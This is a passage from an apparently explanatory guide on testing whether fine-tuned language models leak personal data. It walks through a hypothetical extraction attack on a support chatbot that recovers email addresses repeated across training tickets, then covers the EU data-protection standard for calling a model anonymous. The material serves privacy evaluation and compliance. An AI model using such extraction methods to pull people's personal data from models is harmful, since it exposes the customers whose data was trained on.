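If the company had collected only one response per person, it could have reported a 1% leak rate, statistically indistinguishable from zero. With 1,000 responses per person, the attack recovered 45 of the 300 addresses that appeared in ten tickets, and guessing accounts for only about six of them. The leak rate was still rising at that point, so the test gives no reason to think it would stop at 15%.

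The report would also give the leak probability for each person. Suppose most of the 45 addresses each appeared in fewer than 1% of responses, but one appeared in 22%. An attacker would need only about five tries on average to get that one. The testers should look through the tickets containing that address for whatever made it easy to extract, such as an identical signature block in all ten, and search the real tickets for the same pattern.

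For addresses in a single ticket, the attack did no better than on the decoys, with a margin of about 2.5 points either way. The company's conclusion could then be:

*An attacker with chat access and up to 1,000 responses per person recovered about 13% of email addresses that occurred in ten tickets, beyond what guessing would explain. For addresses in one ticket, we found no leakage above guessing and can rule out more than about 2.5 percentage points for this attack. We did not test other kinds of personal data, attackers who can fine-tune the model, secrets in the context or later versions.*

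This result doesn't support calling Concierge 1.2 private, but it gives the company a reason to remove repeated contact details from the tickets, retrain the model and rerun the test. If the company also used differential privacy, the report would need to state $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, whether the guarantee covers a single ticket or all of a customer's tickets, and how many times a secret can occur before the guarantee no longer limits its leakage.

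### When a developer claims that a model is anonymous

In the EU, calling a model anonymous can have legal consequences, because EU data protection law doesn't apply to anonymous information. Under Opinion 28/2024, which the European Data Protection Board of EU data protection authorities adopted in December 2024, a model is anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting the personal data of people in the training set, or obtaining it through queries, is insignificant. It isn't enough that the developer never meant the model to output personal data. When judging the likelihood, authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

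The Board treats attack tests as one part of the evidence, alongside how the developer chose its data, trained the model and documented its decisions. The tests include membership inference, reproduction of training data and reconstruction attacks. The Board warns that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks.

The opinion sets no numerical threshold for "insignificant", but Concierge 1.2 would have little chance of meeting the standard. An attack that costs $2 per person is well within the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, and it recovered real training data. The developer of the fine-tuning study's $\varepsilon = 5$ model would have a better case for details that occur once, because the model's guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried. For details that occur 50 times, the developer could offer only a short list of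 failed attacks as evidence.
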